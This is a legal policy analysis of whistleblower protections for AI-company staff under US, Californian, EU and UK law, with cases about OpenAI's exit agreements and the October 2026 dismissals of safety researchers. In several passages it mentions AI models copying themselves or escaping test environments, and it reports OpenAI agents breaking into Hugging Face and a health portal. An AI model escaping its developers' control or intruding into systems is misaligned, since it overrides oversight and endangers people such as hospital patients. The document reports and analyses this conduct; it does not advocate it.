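Federal laws on government contractors might protect AI company staff who warn about dangers to the public. These laws forbid companies with federal contracts from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, so the laws could cover many people at frontier laboratories. The wording does not require the danger to be connected to the work the government is paying for, but a court might.

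These federal contractor laws also protect a report only if it goes to certain recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A regulator with no role in the contract may not qualify, so the tester might be protected if she wrote to her senator but not if she wrote to the agency with the most expertise in hospital computers. According to Congress.wiki (2026), the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would amend these laws but keep the danger standard.

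### SB 53's covered employees

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, was one of the first American laws to specifically protect warnings about AI. Its strongest protection is for a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A biosecurity specialist on the safety team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices a model copying itself to another machine might not.

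A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

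- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law would not protect the tester's warning even if she were head of safety, because she fears only ten or twenty deaths. A warning about a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year would probably not qualify either, because those deaths would be separate incidents. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so an employee who had foreseen it would have been protected only if she had reasonable cause to expect something far worse.

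The act lets a covered employee report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. It doesn't mention journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their incident reports to that office. So an employee who wants to correct a misleading incident report should probably write to the Attorney General.

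Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Officers and directors, except those accused of the wrongdoing, receive a quarterly summary of the reports and the responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from reaching them.

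A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer the simpler good-faith standard throughout, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. The difference matters if a company works out who sent an anonymous report, as it easily could if only four people ran the test in question. An employee who acted in good faith but without reasonable cause may then have no other protection.

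SB 53 still gives employees outside the safety team some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that the act's duties are binding, so California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach of them. The act forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the laboratory had publicly claimed that its safeguards prevented escapes, a server engineer who knew otherwise could report that claim without having to estimate likely casualties. But if a company publishes only vague promises, its staff have less to report and auditors have less to check.

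### The late amendments

California's legislators had considered much broader protection. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and subcontractors. Early drafts of SB 53 also covered any employee or contractor, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments replaced this wording in September 2025, shortly before the final votes.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports late changes to California's AI bill and argues that the finished act protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later said at a public event that he couldn't recall key details of those changes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the resulting definition of a covered employee "quite narrow".

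The final act is more generous than an earlier draft in at least one respect, since the threshold fell from more than 100 deaths to 50. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, objected to the higher threshold. AIWI also wanted protection for going to the public, which the act doesn't provide.

Nobody has shown exactly why legislators narrowed the class of employees. A California Assembly analysis lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

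There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says lawmakers must balance public safety against a company's legitimate interest in its trade secrets. An employee who reports a dangerous model may have to describe how the company trained it. A low threshold for protected reports could also bring the Attorney General hundreds of reports about minor problems, such as rude chatbots, and an office with few AI specialists might then miss a report about a biological weapon. People who work on safety are also more likely than other staff to recognise a real danger.

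These arguments are better reasons for limiting what people can report than for limiting who can report it. A contractor's report about a biological weapon is as useful as an employee's and exposes no more trade secrets. The reasonable-cause standard already excludes people who don't understand what they saw. The trade-secret argument is also much weaker for a confidential report to the Attorney General than for an interview with a newspaper.

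Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think California's interpretation of the act could make up for some of its weaknesses. For example, the state could treat anyone who regularly works on a model's security as responsible for addressing risk. It would be harder to interpret "employee" to include a truly independent contractor, or to apply the threshold of "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries to a smaller incident.

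### "Substantial and specific danger"

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect the tester more than any federal law now in force. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. Reasonable belief would be enough, and the report could concern any of these subjects:

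- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system

The security provision has the lowest bar, because a lapse only has to "potentially" allow a theft. An engineer who finds that 300 people share the password to a frontier model's weights could report this without showing that anyone was in danger.

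S. 1792 has no revenue or computing threshold, so it would also cover the engineer at the résumé company, who has seen evidence of age discrimination. But it would apply only to violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws, since states have passed more of them than Congress has. As the bill is written, an employee who reported only that a company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

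The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have experience with them. In 2003, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and she lost her job. In 2008, a federal appeals court hearing her case listed factors for judging such a warning: how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how bad it would be. It said a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify. Chambers eventually won her job back.

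By this measure, a warning that AI might one day wipe out humanity would probably fail, even if sincere. The tester has a better case. If the laboratory runs the model 1,000 times a month and it escapes as often as it did in her tests, it would escape about 30 times a month. She would still have to explain how an escaped model might reach a hospital. That step would have looked speculative in 2024, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a government health portal. The bill's wording also helps her because it covers dangers that AI "may pose".

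S. 1792 protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement and that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. They fear that a worker would have to show both the danger and the failure, and that a company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new committee, to argue that the worker wasn't protected.

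This objection is slightly overstated, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed. The tester has one because she knows the laboratory plans to keep using the model without fixing it. The wording is more dangerous for an employee who discovers a problem on Monday and tells a manager that afternoon. The company hasn't had a chance to respond, so it is hard to say it has failed to. If the manager fires the employee on Tuesday, the company could argue that the report did not concern an AI violation. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this.

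The bill may also leave outside evaluators unprotected, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. A tester paid directly by the laboratory qualifies, but one paid by a staffing agency is less certain to. Six METR researchers have desks at Anthropic and may see as much as its own staff, but METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so they would probably have no protection if Anthropic retaliated against them. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would protect METR's staff without covering people who have only heard rumours about the company.

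S. 1792 doesn't protect reports to the press. Federal employees already have something close to a right to go directly to the public, though Gitau and colleagues call such a right unprecedented in the United States. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from overnight flights, because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure. The bill takes its danger standard from federal employment law but leaves out the freedom to speak to journalists. Some difference is justified because AI companies have trade secrets that a park police force doesn't. Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise that would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, but would never protect disclosure of classified information.

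### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no further progress. S. 1792 and its House companion, H.R. 3460, will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

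Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to speed up the process in June by filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But the Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments that senators submitted on 24 June, all of which the Senate set aside for possible later consideration. Most amendments filed this way never get a vote. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the protections could still become law this year, but only if both chambers approve a text that includes them.

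S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment improves on it by covering contractors as well as employees, but it would do so only if it also covered people such as agency staff or the employees of contracting firms.

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) covers whistleblowers, but the act is only a discussion draft, so Congress cannot vote on it in that form. Sayidali and colleagues rank it below the Senate proposals but credit all three with using a reasonable-belief standard and protecting reports made inside and outside the company.

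The draft could also remove some protections. It would override state laws for three years, including California's frontier AI law, SB 53, but not laws of general application, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). California's general whistleblower statute would therefore stay in force, but SB 53's rules for covered employees might not. If SB 53's safety duties also lapsed, other employees would have fewer violations to report. Whether workers gained overall would depend on how section 113 defines a danger and who can report one.

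### The EU's conditions for going public

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people than the American laws do, but is stricter about which subjects their reports can cover. It covers employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. An outside evaluator working in the EU would very likely qualify. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can go to an authority without telling the company first.

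But the report has to concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers. Article 87 of the AI Act added breaches of that Act to the directive's scope, with effect from 2 August 2026. Before then, someone worried about an AI system had to connect the problem to another area, such as product safety or data protection.

The directive defines a breach as conduct that violates a rule or defeats its purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knows its model escapes in 3% of tests and does nothing may well be in breach, so the tester might have a violation to report in Paris even though she had none in San Francisco. The developer could reply that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument would be strongest for models the company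 uses only in-house, which are the kind she is worried about.

A worker who wants to go public has to meet one of these conditions:

- The worker has reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
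- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

These are sensible conditions, but a company could train, use and replace a model before the three-month deadline passes. The tester could go to a newspaper at once, arguing that deaths in a hospital are irreversible, but her protection would then depend on a court later agreeing that the danger was imminent or obvious.

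The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous, and an encrypted inbox lets the office ask them questions and send updates without learning who they are. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

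The tool accepted reports under the AI Act for eight months before Article 87 gave the people who sent them any protection. Anonymity mattered most during those months, and it still matters to anyone outside the EU. The tester in San Francisco can use the tool today, but a European law is unlikely to stop a Californian company from ending her contract.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly covers dangers that don't involve a breach. Its signs of a healthy safety culture include not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. But workers can't sue a company that has signed the code on the grounds that it lacks one of these signs.

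### Britain's public-interest test

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 would protect the tester's warning even if no law had been broken. It covers information that a worker reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other things. The worker must also reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. A danger to one patient could be enough, whereas SB 53 requires a danger to more than 50 people.

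The danger has to exist already or be likely. The tester would only have to show that she reasonably believes patients are likely to be in danger, not that a patient will probably die. Still, a warning about a very unlikely catastrophe might fail this test in Britain, although it could pass in California, where the risk only has to be foreseeable and material.

The act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work themselves, but not the genuinely self-employed. Its rules get stricter the further outside the company a report goes. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. A worker who tells a regulator must choose one from an official list, and must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true.

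To be protected when going to the press, the worker must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must normally have already raised the matter with the employer or a listed regulator, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The act waives this last condition if the problem is exceptionally serious. A model that could break into hospital computer systems might qualify, but the worker would not know until a tribunal decided the case.

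Choosing a regulator to report to is harder for AI workers than for workers in most industries, because Britain has no general AI regulator. A worker who finds that a chatbot leaks medical records can go to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, but there is no obvious place to report that an unreleased model escapes from its test environment. The AI Security Institute has the right expertise, but it is a research body inside a government department. The government could solve much of this problem by adding the institute to the official list and giving it a secure inbox like the AI Office's.

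## Retaliation, silence agreements and remedies

If Congress enacted S. 1792, the laboratory in San Francisco would break the law if it punished the tester for telling a regulator about the escaping model. She might still keep quiet, because her contract may appear to forbid the report, and she could run out of savings before a lawsuit over a lost job ended.

### Contracts, shares and visas

Almost every technology company makes its staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it reveals no secrets. A former employee who signed one may break it by telling a reporter, "I don't think they take safety seriously."

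These contracts usually can't block a report to the authorities. California forbids employers from preventing reports that its whistleblower laws protect, and S. 1792 would stop workers from signing away its protections. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention dangers that break no law, so it would do little for the tester. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", so a company might argue that revealing its secrets was unlawful.

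An unenforceable clause can still frighten someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable. Senator Grassley's office says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages current and former staff from reporting to the federal government, including Congress.

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which makes the threat of retaliation much larger. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. The company can therefore put pressure on former employees without confiscating their shares, by leaving them out of the next sale.

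Many employment contracts also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without a public hearing and with very limited rights of appeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars employers from making whistleblowers agree in advance to arbitrate claims under the Act, and S. 1792 would do the same for claims under its own provisions. Workers with claims under California law have less protection, because federal arbitration law generally overrides state bans on arbitration clauses. If the company wins in arbitration, its other employees may never hear what the worker had warned about.

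A researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under S. 1792, a worker could sue in federal court only if the Labor Department had failed to decide their complaint within 180 days, by which time a researcher on this visa might have been abroad for four months.

Finding a new sponsor may be hard because only a few companies train frontier models, and their safety staff know one another. S. 1792 forbids employers from blacklisting a whistleblower and covers retaliation after the job ends, but a manager who criticises a whistleblower to another manager by phone leaves little evidence.

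### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to reveal its existence. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake.

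The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

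OpenAI may never have needed to use the power, because an employee deciding whether to sign had to consider what the company could do. The secrecy clause also made it hard to ask former colleagues what had happened to them. The company backed down because of publicity, and Sayidali and colleagues say the law offered little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

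- stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to equity, to suppress criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly, while protecting trade secrets
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

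Companies can adopt most of this list without giving up any secrets. The last request is harder to accept, because an employee and a company will often disagree about whether the other channels have failed. A better version would let an outside body decide that question or require a waiting period except in emergencies.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The letter was therefore also a small piece of evidence for its own complaint.

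### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

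The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Using or threatening to use a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, even if the person never had anything to report. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle SEC charges that included withholding deferred pay from some departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints with a government agency. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 that month because its severance agreements made people give up whistleblower rewards.

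The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. Even a successful case would have done little for someone in Kokotajlo's position, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract that allowed such reports but banned public warnings about a dangerous model could comply with the rule.

### What companies have promised since

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and says they may report to government agencies. Because the policy is public, a former employee or an outside lawyer can check what the company promised.

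Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy went further than OpenAI's policy in one respect: it promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It also set up a channel for anonymous reports that the company was breaking its safety policy. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI made a shorter promise that staff could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Alphabet has long had a public code of conduct that forbids retaliation, but this is a general code that also covers matters such as bribery.

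California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, regardless of their policies. These policies now differ only in what they let people say outside the company, and none gives staff a general right to show confidential material to a journalist or an independent researcher. A promise to allow criticism is still useful. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms, a former employee could say that the company tests its models too quickly, but could not publish the test results to prove it.

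Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of whether AI company staff trust these policies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. This shows that many of them are willing to disagree in public, but signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than sending a regulator a report whose contents identify its author.

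### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI's security team had been looking for the source of a leak after a September article about the design of the company's Astra model, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The team asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages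 in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

OpenAI said that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

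The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. In it they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members*. They also gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
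|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |

Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as evidence that companies can't police themselves. He notes that two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent evaluator.

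OpenAI's security concerns also deserve consideration, because a leaked model design could help a competitor or a hostile government. The company had recently seen an engineer arrested for allegedly bugging a sensitive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. Disappearing messages make it hard for a security team to establish what someone shared, but many people with nothing to hide use them, so their use doesn't show that anybody sent secrets.

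Outsiders cannot check either account without evidence that OpenAI holds. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had a serious reason to act if the researchers passed on that kind of detail without permission, but a poor one if they discussed only what METR needed for its investigation.

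On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to Constantin, the executives reportedly answered that slowing down the testing would delay the models' release.

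If the researchers are right, the dispute has already made colleagues who still work at OpenAI afraid to speak. OpenAI could have reduced this fear, whatever its reasons, by giving each researcher a written explanation and letting an independent reviewer see the evidence in confidence. It could also agree in advance on what an evaluator's contact may share, and name someone who can answer quickly when the contact is unsure. Searches of personal phones need similar limits, because a phone may contain messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. An outside lawyer could search for the suspected material and show the company only what is relevant.

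### Whom the researchers told

A retaliation claim requires a protected disclosure, so the three researchers' first obstacle would be their choice of whom to tell. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knows of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety group, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

Bullock is right that if any nonprofit could receive protected disclosures, a competitor could set one up. But this concern is weaker for an evaluator the company has invited in, which already works under confidentiality terms. The evaluator also can't do its job if its contact at the company fears dismissal for answering questions. A narrow law could protect truthful answers to an appointed evaluator about matters within the agreed scope.

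The researchers might have a better claim based on what they told managers. They had reportedly campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible. All three worked on safety and might count as covered employees under SB 53. But they would have to show that they had warned of a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and an opinion about model design might not be enough.

They could also have gone to the government. In the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks. A covered employee who gave Bonta's office evidence of a catastrophic risk would have had much stronger protection than one who gave it to a friend at a nonprofit.

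### Contributing factors

Employers seldom admit that they dismissed someone for reporting a danger, and may have had several reasons. A strict law would make the worker prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. Most modern American whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, use an easier test with two stages:

1. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The worker has to show only that this is more likely than not.
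2. The burden then shifts to the employer, which must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law also use this test, and S. 1792 would adopt it by reference to an aviation safety law. The second stage is demanding because the company needs clear and convincing evidence. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a company would have fired an engineer anyway for missing deadlines, that would be enough in an ordinary civil case, but under this test the engineer would win.

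OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI had told him he was being fired instead of warned because of a memo he had written about the company's security. OpenAI denied that concerns he had raised led to his departure.

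If Aschenbrenner's account is true and the memo counted as a protected disclosure, he would pass the first stage even though the leak was also a reason for his firing. OpenAI would probably fail the second stage, because without the memo it would only have warned him.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided whether a worker must also prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant the reports in their favour. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in February 2012, and said it was cutting jobs. A jury awarded Murray roughly $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent.

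The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Murray had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that anyone at UBS bore him ill will. A manager who removes a researcher for making a report can therefore break the law even if the manager only wants a calmer team.

In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial on another ground, so he still didn't get his money. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision, but the appeals court held that the report had to have actually affected it.

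Suppose Congress changed the law to protect Korbak's communications with METR, and he sued over a similar dismissal. His statement that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he talked to METR would largely satisfy the first stage if a court believed it. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired anybody who handled the information the same way. The best evidence would be how it treated other people who broke the same rule but raised no concerns. In Wang's case, a court could ask what OpenAI did when other employees opened mail they were not supposed to read.

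Timing is also evidence of retaliation. Since 2024, California's general whistleblower law has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is more generous to workers, because once they show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. British law protects dismissed employees less, because the report must be the only or main reason for the dismissal.

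### What winning is worth

A successful whistleblower can receive several kinds of remedy, which suit AI staff to different degrees.

| Remedy | Example | Weakness for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | S. 1792 would restore the worker's job and seniority | The worker returns to the managers who dismissed them |
| Back pay | Single under Sarbanes-Oxley, double under Dodd-Frank and S. 1792 | It shrinks if the worker soon finds another job |
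| Damages and legal costs | S. 1792 covers both | The value of lost shares can be hard to prove |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation under California's general law | A large developer would hardly notice it |
| Anonymity | The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer | It fails if few people knew the facts |

Double back pay can be much less than a fired whistleblower loses. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher with a $400,000 salary because she reported a problem. If she is out of work for nine months, she loses $300,000 in salary, and S. 1792 would give her $600,000. If she finds an equally paid job after three months, she would get only $200,000. But she might also have lost $2 million in shares that would have vested over the next two years. Unless a court included the shares in her award, she would still be much worse off for having made the report, and she might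 wait years for any payment.

S. 1792 appears to give workers up to six years to sue in federal court, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. The aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows allows only 90 days for that complaint, so a worker who waits four months might never reach court. Congress could fix this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

Sarbanes-Oxley offers whistleblowers a good remedy, reinstatement, but so few won their cases in the law's early years that it can't have reassured many people. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, found that in the first three years employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to its administrative judges. Some of the complaints were surely weak, but Moberly also found that officials had often misapplied the law,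 including the burden of proof.

Income during the dispute may matter more than a large award at the end. In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower has seven days to apply for interim relief. If a tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying wages until the full hearing. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found indirect support for this kind of help in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). When American states raised unemployment benefits, workers made more complaints about safety violations, presumably because losing a job was less frightening.

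### Fraud, tips and rewards

Finance has the best evidence on what makes insiders speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases with an outside whistleblower, more than auditors or the SEC did.

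In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, pushed into resigning or moved to a different role.

Dyck and colleagues also found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money it recovers. The Act applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. The comparison suggests that money encourages people to come forward, but it doesn't prove this, because health care differs from other industries in many ways and the sample leaves out undiscovered frauds.

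The Dodd-Frank Act extended whistleblower rewards to securities law in 2010. The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested whether these rewards prevented fraud. Some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so Dodd-Frank changed less for them. Berger and Lee compared these companies, before and after the act, with companies that faced rewards for the first time. The likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others. This comparison is better evidence than a fall in fraud after 2010 alone would be, but undiscovered fraud can't be counted directly, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

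In 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England looked at the American schemes and found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also warned that such schemes would be costly to run. Most of the better studies came later, so the regulators' conclusion now looks weaker.

### Rewards for AI whistleblowers

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 provides rewards for whistleblowers. Copying the SEC's programme would be difficult because its rewards are funded by fines, and many dangerous uses of AI break no law. If the tester reported the escaping model, for example, there would be no fine from which to pay a reward.

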